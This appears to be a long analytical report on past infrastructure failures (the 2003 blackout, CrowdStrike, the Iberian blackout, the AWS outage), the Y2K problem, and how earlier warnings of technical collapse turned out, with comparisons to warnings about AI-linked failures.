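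Carrier crews had decades to practise with equipment that changed slowly. Engineers who install hundreds of urgent patches a month have much less chance to learn how their system behaves before it changes again. The Berkeley findings are therefore less reassuring about hurried repairs than about a well-run control room.

### Three sources of surprise

Investigations of large failures repeatedly turn up three things that the people in charge had not expected:

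- An *unknown dependency* is a need for another system that operators have not recognised. It makes *R* higher than they think.
- A *dormant fault* is a mistake that does no harm until rare conditions set it off. If many systems share it, *β* is high even though every test has gone well.
- A *harmful protection* is a safety measure that does damage itself, usually because its designers had a different emergency in mind.

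The four failures below involved at least two of these each, and none of the investigators traced them to an AI system's decision.

### North America, August 2003

At 3:05 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the grid in northern Ohio could have coped with any one of more than 800 possible mishaps, according to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. It therefore met what grid operators call the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single element. About an hour later, a blackout hit an area with some 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

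The trouble had begun shortly after 2:14 p.m., when the alarm software stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. Nobody noticed, because FirstEnergy had no alert for this kind of failure. Unprocessed data piled up, and at 2:41 the server running the software failed. A backup server took over automatically, as it should when hardware breaks. But the transfer carried over the program in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

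Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines shut down between 3:05 and 3:42 after touching trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The first was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Each loss moved more power onto the remaining lines. The N-1 criterion guards against losing one line, after which operators have 30 minutes to prepare for the next loss. That works if lines fail independently and operators know about each failure. These failures shared a cause, which the Task Force identified as poor tree-trimming, and the operators did not know about them.

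Neighbouring companies telephoned FirstEnergy about lines that seemed to have failed. One operator dismissed such a call because it conflicted with the control room's own information. The regional coordinator, MISO, could not see FirstEnergy's problems early enough because its model of the grid lacked live data on a line belonging to another company. This was an unknown dependency, in addition to the dormant fault in the alarm software, which the backup inherited.

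### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, so a crash in it can crash the whole computer. In February 2024 the company released a version with a new way of detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the detection rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20.

The fault did no harm for almost five months, because every rule accepted any value in the twenty-first place and the program never had to look there. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) recounts that the new feature passed a stress test on 5 March and that four sets of rules went out safely in March and April. The company cites those successes among its reasons for trusting the next release, but they were no evidence about the fault, because none of them made the program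 look in the twenty-first place.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a rule that did specify something in the twenty-first place. The company's checking program approved the rule because the program, too, assumed there were 21 pieces of information. Windows computers then tried to read a value that did not exist, and crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule 78 minutes later, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems had begun restarting repeatedly. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. It took ten days to get about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows computers running the software back online.

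This was almost a pure common-mode failure. The computers all received the same fault from the same supplier, so the failure did not have to spread from one computer to another. It was also a case of a protection causing harm, since the update was meant to help detect new attacks. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once to respond quickly to threats. Customers who had chosen an older version could therefore still receive the bad rule.

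### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 started with voltage that was too high, whereas many blackouts start with too little power. Power lines carrying little electricity tend to push voltage up, so grids need equipment that lowers it by absorbing what engineers call reactive power.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a 49-member panel to investigate. The briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how earlier remedies left the grid exposed to high voltage. Around midday, Spanish and French operators noticed power swinging back and forth across the network. They calmed the swings with agreed measures, but these also left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. While voltage was low during the swings, operators had disconnected some of the devices that lower it. Staff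 switched these devices by hand, and at 12:32 p.m. only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use.

Then power plants began to disconnect:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces producing 928 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
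| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage across the peninsula reaches zero, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) |

Plants disconnect to protect their own equipment from high voltage. But many had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest. There was little margin, because Spain allowed voltage on its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts and plants could switch off at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The panel also found that many plants' protective settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

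The last safeguard was automatic load shedding, designed for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers leaves lines even more lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage. The panel concluded that load shedding could not have stopped this kind of blackout. The Spanish government's committee went further and found that it may have contributed to the surge, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

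Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900, which was all the demand on each country's mainland grid. Restoring supply took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The blame is still disputed. The government's committee held the grid operator largely responsible, saying it had scheduled the wrong mix of power plants. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), attributed the blackout to accumulated circumstances that went far beyond the N-1 criterion, and said some plants had disconnected improperly. Both accounts could be partly right. The ENTSO-E panel found no single root cause, and Modern Power Systems reports that the reasons for two of the early disconnections are unknown.

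### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a dormant fault in the company's northern Virginia data centres. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use, relies on an automatic system to update its network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three copies of the updating program ran independently so that updates could continue if one failed.

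Just before midnight Pacific time, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the list, a second copy had already installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the new list with its old one. The second copy then ran its normal clean-up and deleted the old list as out of date. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the automatic system could not repair the record. Each program had worked as its designers intended, but the timing was unusual.

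Engineers restored the addresses in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage lasted almost 12 hours more. The system that manages AWS's rented servers could not stay in regular contact with each machine without DynamoDB. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to reconnect to so many machines at once that its attempts timed out before they finished, and it stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers eventually slowed incoming requests and restarted parts of the system.

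Automatic health checks, meant as a protection, then made things worse. New servers came online before their network settings reached them, so the checks marked working equipment as broken and took it out of service. This left some customers with too little capacity. Engineers fixed the problem at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal.

The outage also exposed dependencies outside Virginia. Some customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not log in to run queries in any region because a defect sent Redshift's user lookups to Virginia. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but then blocked legitimate users because the account system was returning incorrect responses, and the site's designers had prepared only for it to return none.

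SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Disney+, Snapchat and the payment app Venmo among the services that went down. In the same article, Harshit Omar, a co-founder of the software company FluidCloud, said that AI adoption and code written with AI were making infrastructure more complex and fragile. That may be true in general, but nothing in AWS's account suggests that AI caused this outage.

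### What people knew beforehand

Before each of these failures, someone knew about the general weakness, but there is little sign that anyone foresaw the particular chain of events.

The clearest neglected warnings came before the 2003 blackout. The Task Force found that poor tree-trimming, operator training and communication with neighbours had also contributed to earlier North American blackouts. Earlier investigators had recommended remedies, but the industry's standards body had no effective way to track whether companies adopted them. The failure of a control room's alarm and monitoring system was a new cause. However, FirstEnergy's staff knew that the alarm software had failed before, though never in this way, and the company had already decided to replace the whole system.

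Rules had long required Spain's wind and solar plants to be able to help control voltage, but the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, did not use that ability. It planned to start in the last quarter of 2025, about half a year after the blackout, according to EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute. Its parent company, Redeia, had also told investors in February 2025 that renewable plants without the right technical abilities could disconnect during disturbances and affect supply. Still, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind, and engineers had no earlier European blackout from rising voltage to learn from.

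AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure, in September 2015, that also spread to other services in the same region. Anyone who read it could have predicted that losing DynamoDB would bring down many other services, but not that a slow program and a clean-up routine would erase DynamoDB's addresses.

CrowdStrike reports no earlier warning about the missing twenty-first value, but the broader danger of updating everyone at once was familiar. In April 2010, a faulty update from another security company, McAfee, crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike also released its main software in stages, which shows that its engineers understood the risk.

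These cases suggest that experts' warnings about how a system could fail deserve more trust than their predictions of when it will. An engineer who warned in early 2025 that Spanish plants could not control voltage properly had good evidence for the weakness. But the date of the blackout depended on that day's power swings, switching decisions and plant settings, which nobody could have known months ahead. For the same reason, operators can't reasonably ask a critic to name the exact fault that will cause the next failure.

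Such warnings look more useful in hindsight than they were, however. Investigators work backwards from a disaster, so they find the one overdue repair that mattered but do not count the overdue repairs at other companies that never led to a blackout. A fair test of expert warnings has to include those that no failure followed, and separate the warnings that were wrong from those where someone fixed the problem in time.

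## Was the year 2000 computer problem a real danger?

The best-known warning of a mass failure that didn't happen was about the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. In the late 1990s, economists, engineers and officials warned that a shortcut in how computers stored dates could disrupt banks, power and telecommunications when 1999 ended. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and then very little went wrong. Most people who worked on the repairs think their work prevented a disaster, while sceptics think the danger was never great.

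### The two-digit fault

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so 1999 became 99 and 2000 became 00. Suppose a hospital's program calculates the age of a patient born in 1962 by subtracting the birth year from the current year. In 1999 it correctly gets 99 − 62 = 37, but in 2000 it gets 00 − 62 = −62. The program might then stop, treat the patient as 62 by dropping the minus sign, or pass the wrong age to another system. Sorting by date can also fail. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that an automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because it treated 99 as later than 00.

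Organisations had four main remedies:

- *Expansion* adds two digits to every stored year. It is permanent, but programmers must also change every program that reads the data.
- *Windowing* keeps the two digits and changes how the program reads them. If it takes 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050, and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999, the sum above becomes 2000 − 1962 = 38. But a patient born in 1945 now seems to have been born in 2045.
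- *Replacement* gets rid of the old program or device.
- *Clock rollback* sets the computer to an earlier year, which keeps it running with the wrong date.

Windowing and rollback are quick but only postpone the problem. In *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?*, Ambasna-Jones cites an estimate that 80 per cent of the computers fixed in 1999 used windowing. Most fixes outside the United States were rollbacks, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

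### What people predicted

In July 1997 the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni estimated a 30 per cent chance of a worldwide recession in 2000 as severe as that of 1973–74. He raised this to 40 per cent in November and to 60 per cent in March 1998, after reading the US government's reports on its own repairs. In *Year 2000 Recession?*, Yardeni (1998) wrote that the recession could last at least a year and cut US output by at least 4 per cent. He admitted that there was "nothing scientific" about his probability estimate, and that he relied on the government's progress because he had no similar reports for business. Still, he specified an event, size, place, date, cause and probability, which is more than any of the four AI warnings of 2026 does.

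Gartner, the company behind one of those four, was also a prominent forecaster of year 2000 failures. It expected up to two-thirds of businesses in some countries to have at least one "mission critical" failure, according to Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely*. In January 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* put the expected share at half of all companies in Japan and 15 per cent in the United States. A few writers predicted the end of modern society, and some people stored water and canned food.

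John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's preparations, did not expect mass failures, because he thought the repairs would succeed, but he believed the danger without them was enormous. In a January 2000 interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000), he said that if people had stopped working on the problem two years earlier, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened and complicated payroll systems would have failed.

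Other people expected little. The Australian Treasury thought that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, came round to a similar view. In July 1998 he had given these rough probabilities for Britain:

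| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours | 5% |
| Lesser but significant disruption, such as failures of some local utilities | 15% |
| Disruption arising indirectly from business failures overseas | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

He changed his mind after the university checked the systems in its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, some of which treat patients or run particle accelerators. Most of the systems were fine, and many of the rest only needed someone to reset the date. Suppliers had patches for the expensive equipment. The university had to replace a few devices, including burglar alarms, electronic door controls and some laboratory instruments. None of these would have caused a catastrophe if everyone had ignored them until January. When an electronic door control fails, for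 example, someone can fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) concluded on 11 December that "while lots of things may break, few of them will matter much". Even he was slightly too gloomy, as he still expected some major industrial accidents and would not have been surprised if a big company collapsed. He later told Ambasna-Jones that the media had not been interested in his reassurance.

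The Cambridge survey is unusually good evidence because it examined what unrepaired systems would have done. But suppliers had already patched equipment such as hospital scanners. The survey therefore suggests that most of the checking by customers was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the suppliers' repairs were unnecessary.

### The cost, and the faults that got through

Nobody knows what the repairs cost. For the United States, the Senate committee lists estimates of $100 billion from the Department of Commerce, $134 billion from the research firm IDC, and $150 billion to $225 billion from Gartner. For the world, Koskinen favoured $200 billion, which he reached by roughly doubling the Commerce figure, while IDC estimated $320 billion and a Newsweek journalist $500 billion. Ambasna-Jones quotes Ian Hugo, who wrote Britain's year 2000 standards, as putting the cost at almost a trillion.

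Cost estimates vary partly because organisations had no common rule about what to count. Many companies replaced old systems that they would have replaced within two or three years anyway. If they counted the full price as a year 2000 cost, the totals exaggerate both the repair effort and any waste.

The Senate committee also collected reports of hundreds of faults, though it could not verify them all or confirm that the date change had caused them. A failure at a bank caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the US health programme for older people. In the far east of Russia, 8,900 people lost heating when a boiler pump failed. A fault at a Ukrainian nuclear plant cut its output by 45 per cent.

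The worst harm to patients may have come from a fault much like the one in the hospital example. The Gulf Times reports that a system nine British hospitals used to screen for Down's syndrome got women's dates of birth wrong from January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results, and the hospitals told high-risk women that they needed no further tests. No one discovered the error until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

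Some repairs caused new problems. Communications of the ACM describes a faulty fix at the Pentagon that stopped all processing of satellite intelligence for almost three hours. The attempt to correct it left very little data coming from five satellites for several days. In Milwaukee, an update to prepare a telephone company's software for 2000 introduced so many errors into the directory that the company had to reprint part of it.

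### The countries that did little

Some countries did far more than others to repair the year 2000 problem. This difference provides a natural experiment, which is a comparison between groups that circumstances, rather than a researcher, have treated differently.

Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and Italian organisations repaired only critical systems. Taskforce 2000, a British group, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Anderson had noticed that BT and Unilever were spending more than £100 million each while companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic with similar equipment were doing nothing, and he wrote that "they could not both be right". Yet when the new year came, there were few serious problems in the countries that had done little or among small businesses, many of which had done nothing.

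The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks this shows that the English-speaking countries wasted most of their money. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most systems needed only "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear, with an exception for a few critical systems that had to run continuously.

Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available before the deadline. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would happen in 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. He says that because nobody had reported the failure of a critical system before the deadline, the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

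That last step is too hasty. If failures happen at random and three are expected in a year, the chance of seeing none is about 5 per cent, so a year with none is still reasonably compatible with an expected number of up to three. On Gartner's proportions, an expected three in 1999 would mean five or six in 2000. That many failures would hardly matter at small firms but might at large banks.

Quiggin attributes the widespread overspending to managers' fear of blame. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get little credit for the savings but might face a lawsuit if something broke, whereas a manager who repaired everything could always say that the repairs had worked. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a 1999 Department of Commerce report, similarly predicted that some firms would copy their competitors defensively. Koskinen defended the spending by saying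 that big companies were not naive, but his remark that no manager could excuse a major failure by pointing to the money saved tends to support Quiggin's explanation.

### Did late starters borrow other people's repairs?

Defenders of the spending reply that even countries that did little had some protection. Microsoft and other suppliers sold the same software in many countries, so a repair in one place could protect customers elsewhere. An article in The Conversation makes this argument about South Korea, Russia and small businesses.

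Late starters could also work much more cheaply. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with World Bank funding, reports that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but eventually only a few cents, because automated tools improved. Late starters also knew where to look. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which engineers tested for about a year without finding a problem, so anyone who started later could skip them.

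Countries also differed in how much they depended on computers. Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries used analogue controls, which did not use the date. The Senate committee added that operators in many places switched to manual control or kept extra staff on duty that night. There may also have been more faults abroad than people admitted. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international monitoring website, although reliable news services had reported many there.

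Quiggin argues that lower dependence on computers might explain why very poor countries fared well, but not why Italy did, since computers were widespread there. He adds that less advanced countries should have had more old software with two-digit dates. If these countries borrowed repairs from elsewhere, he asks, why did Australia not wait and do the same?

Australia could probably have relied more on tests and fixes done elsewhere, but someone had to test the lifts before others could use the results. A large bank that had written millions of lines of its own code could not wait for another company to patch it. Koskinen says major banks worked on their code for several years.

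The cooperation centre tried to compare countries' spending relative to their number of automated systems. Its index for 50 countries ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a ratio of 159 to 1. The centre attributes part of the gap to falling repair prices. If Sweden paid $1.50 per line of code and Bulgaria paid 3 cents, price would account for a factor of 50, and Sweden would have done about three times as much work per system. Falling prices could therefore explain most of the gap, but only if nearly all of Sweden's work was done early and nearly all of Bulgaria's was done late, which nobody has shown.

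The comparison with Italy is also limited because Italy did repair critical systems, though not very thoroughly, and Koskinen says that central bankers worked with their counterparts around the world to protect financial transactions. Italy's quiet new year is therefore decent evidence that checking every fax machine and microwave oven was a waste, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the banks had done nothing.

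To settle the matter, researchers would need records from a large sample of individual systems rather than national totals. The records would have to show who had repaired each system and when, whether it had received a supplier's patch, how much its owner depended on it, and what happened after the date change. Researchers could also have run copies of unrepaired programs with the clock set to 2000 and recorded the results, as some organisations did in their own tests.

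Nobody appears to have assembled such data. Most private organisations kept their test results to themselves. Quiggin found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the size of the problem or the value of the repairs when he reviewed the subject 25 years later in *Y2K*. The nearest thing is two figures in the Senate committee's list. More than 15 per cent of French small businesses had malfunctions, compared with about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain, where the campaign for repairs was much bigger. One would expect this difference if repairs prevented many faults, few of them serious. But the figures cover different kinds of firms and may come from surveys with different questions.

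### The prevention paradox

A warning that leads to successful repairs looks like a false alarm afterwards. This is called the prevention paradox. Koskinen complained about it when people who had seen the repairs succeed began to ask whether there had ever been a problem.

In countries that repaired their systems thoroughly, the quiet new year was only weak evidence that the warnings had been wrong. Suppose that, if the warnings were right, a country that repaired nothing had an 80 per cent chance of serious disruption, and that thorough repair removed 95 per cent of this risk. A country that repaired thoroughly then had a 4 per cent chance of disruption and a 96 per cent chance of a quiet new year. If the warnings were wrong, the chance of a quiet new year was close to 100 per cent. A quiet new year was therefore only about 1.04 times as likely if the warnings were wrong as if they were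 right. Someone who began at even odds should now think there is about a 51 per cent chance that the warnings were wrong.

The paradox does not show that a warning was right either, because people could defend a worthless warning in the same way if somebody had spent money responding to it.

Countries that repaired little are more informative. If their efforts removed only half of the risk, each had a 60 per cent chance of a quiet new year even if the warnings were right. Three quiet countries would then favour the sceptics by 4.6 to 1 (1 divided by 0.6³), assuming their outcomes were independent. The missing data on patches from abroad matters a great deal, because if those patches had removed 95 per cent of the risk there too, the evidence would again shrink to almost nothing.

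The paradox applies only to warnings about what will happen without repairs, such as Koskinen's claim about the stock exchange. It does not apply to Yardeni's 60 per cent forecast of a global recession, because he had already allowed for most systems being fixed in time. He also wrote that the problem would be a non-event "only if the global network is fixed 100%". That was wrong, because organisations did not fix everything and there was still no global recession in 2000. His 60 per cent forecast was poor too, though one miss at those odds cannot show that he was badly calibrated.

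### Three claims, three verdicts

**Date faults in financial and administrative software were real.** Anderson saw one in 1986 at a bank installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would start to fail 180 days before 2000, followed by 90-day deposits and finally ordinary accounts. The bank went ahead and later spent heavily on repairs. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 per cent of its systems would have stopped without repairs, though this figure comes from people who had an interest in justifying their work.

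Large organisations were right to repair their central systems, and Quiggin largely agrees about the critical ones. It is uncertain whether neglecting the repairs would have caused a *mass* failure, since banks might have fixed many faults within days. Most small firms were probably better off waiting to fix systems until they failed. But that approach works only if somebody notices the failure, and for months nobody noticed that the Down's syndrome test results were wrong.

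**The fear that embedded chips would fail widely was mostly mistaken.** These small processors sit inside equipment such as pumps, lifts and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the prediction to 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate committee. Koskinen put the number of chips in the world at 30 to 50 billion, so the forecast fell from about a billion failures to a few hundred thousand. The chips counted as failures often just displayed the wrong date.

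Engineers discovered the error by testing chips rather than by repairing them, so the prevention paradox does not apply here. They also found some problems in the computers that controlled the equipment. For example, the system that switched runway lights on and off depended on the date, although the lights themselves did not.

**Cascades between sectors did not happen, but the test was weak.** In November 1999, Scoop's *World Bank, US State Dept. Warn Of Big Y2K Crisis* carried a prediction that linked failures would build up over weeks and months. By the end of February 2000, the Senate committee had found no serious disruption. It did list "cascading failures" in Pakistan's power lines, but did not confirm that the date change caused them.

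Under the branching model of cascades, which is only a rough guide, about 7 per cent of initial faults would have grown into cascades of a hundred failures or more if each failure had caused 0.99 others on average. Several hundred faults should then have produced a dozen or more such cascades. There were none, so these faults cannot have spread nearly that easily. But most of them were minor, and operators had extra staff ready to contain them, so this is only weak evidence about what would have happened if several large banks or power companies had failed at once.

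### How far the comparison with AI goes

Everyone knew when the year 2000 would begin, so organisations could plan backwards from the date, set their clocks forward to rehearse it, and bring in extra staff for one night. The warnings about AI-linked failures come with no date, and a water company cannot keep its emergency team on duty for 18 months. It also cannot rehearse an attack through a vulnerability that nobody has found yet.

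The number of two-digit years in software was roughly fixed by the late 1990s, so each successful repair left fewer to fix. Today, engineers constantly add new code, some of it written by AI, which brings new vulnerabilities. Repairing a thousand vulnerabilities reduces the danger only if they are serious and new ones are not being added just as fast.

The biggest difference between the year 2000 problem and AI failures in critical infrastructure is the role of attackers. Date faults occurred wherever programmers had happened to leave them, and most of those places turned out to be harmless. An attacker can search for the few places where a fault would do the most damage. Attackers also undermine two practices that kept year 2000 repairs cheap. Engineers could publish every date fix to help everyone, but a published security patch can help attackers too. Waiting to repair a system until it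 fails is also much riskier when the first sign of failure may be an intruder who has already wiped the backups.

Quiggin's evidence that people overspent on date faults therefore gives little reason to expect overspending on defences against AI-linked attacks. It is more relevant to accidents, where there is no attacker and a company can often wait and see. But the software that companies rely on has also changed since 2000. Martyn Thomas, who led year 2000 services at the consulting firm Deloitte and audited the preparations of Britain's air traffic control, argued in a lecture (Thomas, 2017) that the risk of catastrophic failure had become much higher than in 1999.

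## How have other warnings of sudden technical failure turned out?

The warning about the year 2000 problem is only one case, too few to show how often such warnings come true. The table adds seven other warnings and a large failure that no prominent expert appears to have predicted. A warning with no deadline counts as unresolved until the failure happens, because it can't be proven wrong.

| Warning | Date | Mechanism named | What people did | Outcome |
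|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0pht hackers could take down the internet in 30 minutes | May 1998 | Cutting the biggest networks off from one another | Suppliers patched one fault, by a member's account; secure routing came slowly | Unresolved |
| "Cyber Pearl Harbor" | October 2012, and often before | Attackers seize the controls of trains, water and power during a physical attack | Congress did not pass the proposed law; the president issued an order in 2013 | Unresolved |
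| Conficker worm will strike on 1 April | Early 2009 | Infected computers receive new orders | Volunteers blocked the web addresses it would use | False alarm |
| Texas power plants need protection from cold | August 2011 | Equipment freezes | Too little | Came true, February 2021 |
| Hospitals must patch a Windows fault | March and April 2017 | Attackers enter unpatched computers | Many hospitals did not patch | Came true, May 2017 (WannaCry) |
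| Log4Shell | December 2021 | Attackers run their own programs through a common software component | Organisations patched in a hurry | No known mass failure; unresolved |
| Volt Typhoon | Since May 2023 | Chinese hackers keep hidden access for use in a crisis | Agencies removed some of it | Unresolved |
| No prominent warning | – | – | – | Rogers network failure in Canada, July 2022 |

### Texas and WannaCry

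On 2 February 2011, a cold spell left about 1.3 million electricity customers in the US Southwest without power at the same time, according to NERC's *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, investigated with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and in August they published recommendations for preventing a repeat. One concern was winterising, which means adding insulation, heaters and the like so that equipment keeps working in the cold. Many plant owners already did this, but Energy Policy Update (2011) notes that no state, regional or NERC standard required it. Texas had been through a very similar event in 1989, and FERC (2011) found that nobody had used its lessons to prevent the new one.

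Ten years later, more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 people died, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). The report counts this as the fourth cold spell in ten years to endanger the grid. Power plants unexpectedly lost more than four times as much capacity as in 2011. Operators cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing, but this also cut power to gas facilities that supplied fuel to power plants. FERC quoted its chairman, Rich Glick, as saying that the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on". Binding rules on preparing for cold took effect only in April 2023, according to JD Supra's *FERC and NERC Take Action on Winter*.

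The 2011 recommendations included no predicted date, but past weather gave a rough base rate. If such severe cold came once every 22 years, the gap between 1989 and 2011, the chance of it happening again within ten years was about 37 per cent. An estimate from a single gap could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a plant owner could still have seen from it that the risk was large.

WannaCry, a worm that locked computers and demanded a ransom, spread on 12 May 2017 through a Windows fault that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and some other services. It also led to an estimated 19,000 or more cancelled appointments.

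NHS Digital, which ran national computer services, had asked trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install the patch, according to The Independent's *Health Department told to 'get its act together'*. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. All of them failed, but NHS Digital had no power to make them fix anything. In October 2016, a smaller ransomware attack on one trust in northern England had led to 2,800 cancelled appointments.

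NHS Digital had warned about the fault but had not predicted the worm or its date. WannaCry did less damage than it might have because a security researcher found and activated a kill switch the same evening. Twenty of the 25 infected trusts that ran emergency hospitals kept treating urgent patients throughout the weekend. The warning of a serious attack came true, but it is debatable whether the result was a mass failure.

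### Conficker and 1 April 2009

By early 2009, the Conficker worm had infected millions of Windows computers. Each one checked 250 web addresses every day for new instructions. Software companies, academics and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's author could use them. The author responded with a new version that would choose from 50,000 addresses a day, starting on 1 April.

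Journalists treated the date as the day of an attack, but nothing happened, as the best-informed people had expected. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for, the working group's members weren't particularly worried about a catastrophe that day. They did worry that the hype would hurt their work when the day passed quietly.

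Hypponen (2009), in *The Conficker Mystery*, reprinted a Q&A in which the security company F-Secure told the public not to expect anything visible on 1 April. Computers infected with the new version of Conficker could already pass updates directly to one another, so the worm's author had no need to wait for that date. Hypponen also listed five earlier worms as cases where a trigger date had caused alarm but little damage. The list understated the harm from one of them, CIH, which damaged hundreds of thousands of computers in 1999.

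About a week later, the author sent an update by the direct route. The update used the infected computers to send spam and sell fake antivirus software. The working group probably kept the author from controlling the millions of computers that had older versions. But blocking addresses can't explain why the author did nothing worse with the newer version, since the author could still reach those computers. The Rendon Group suggests that the attention may have scared the author off, but also that the author didn't seem to have tried very hard.

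The false alarm was therefore about the date. Phillip Porras, whose team at the research institute SRI had analysed the worm, told The New York Times that in the worst case it could disrupt the internet itself. He was describing what the worm could do, so the lack of disruption on 1 April did not prove him wrong.

### Warnings that time cannot refute

L0pht was a Boston-area hacker group that looked for security faults and publicised them. Seven members testified to a US Senate committee on 19 May 1998. When the chairman asked whether they could make the internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes, Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, replied that just one of them could. According to the Senate transcript, Zatko said that weaknesses in old protocols would let them cut off big networks such as AT&T and MCI from each other, and that people would need a few days to work out what was happening.

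CBS News reported at the time that some internet security experts thought the group's claims might be hyperbole. Accounts also conflict on whether the danger still existed. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Weak Computer Security in the Government* (1998) states that nobody had done anything to fix the problem. But in Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025), an oral history, L0pht member Cris Thomas recalls that suppliers had already patched the fault before the hearing. If Thomas is right, the most famous claim in the testimony may have been out of date when the senators heard it.

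The broader weakness was real, because networks largely accepted routing information from other networks on trust. In April 1997, a faulty router at a small provider had accidentally disrupted much of the internet. Chris Wysopal, another member, told Decipher that engineers produced a secure standard a couple of years after the hearing but that nobody had implemented it some 18 years later. In *A Disaster Foretold*, Timberg (2015) presents the testimony as a missed opportunity. Nobody has taken down the whole internet in the 28 years since the hearing, but that doesn't refute the claim, which was about what the hackers could do.

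Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, gave an even broader warning in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012). He described attackers derailing trains, contaminating water and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He called the worst case, in which several such attacks were combined with a physical one, a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He had used the phrase many times before, according to Garamone's *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (2012). George Tenet, the CIA director, had spoken in 1998 of a potential "crippling blow", according to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Cyber Attack* (1998).

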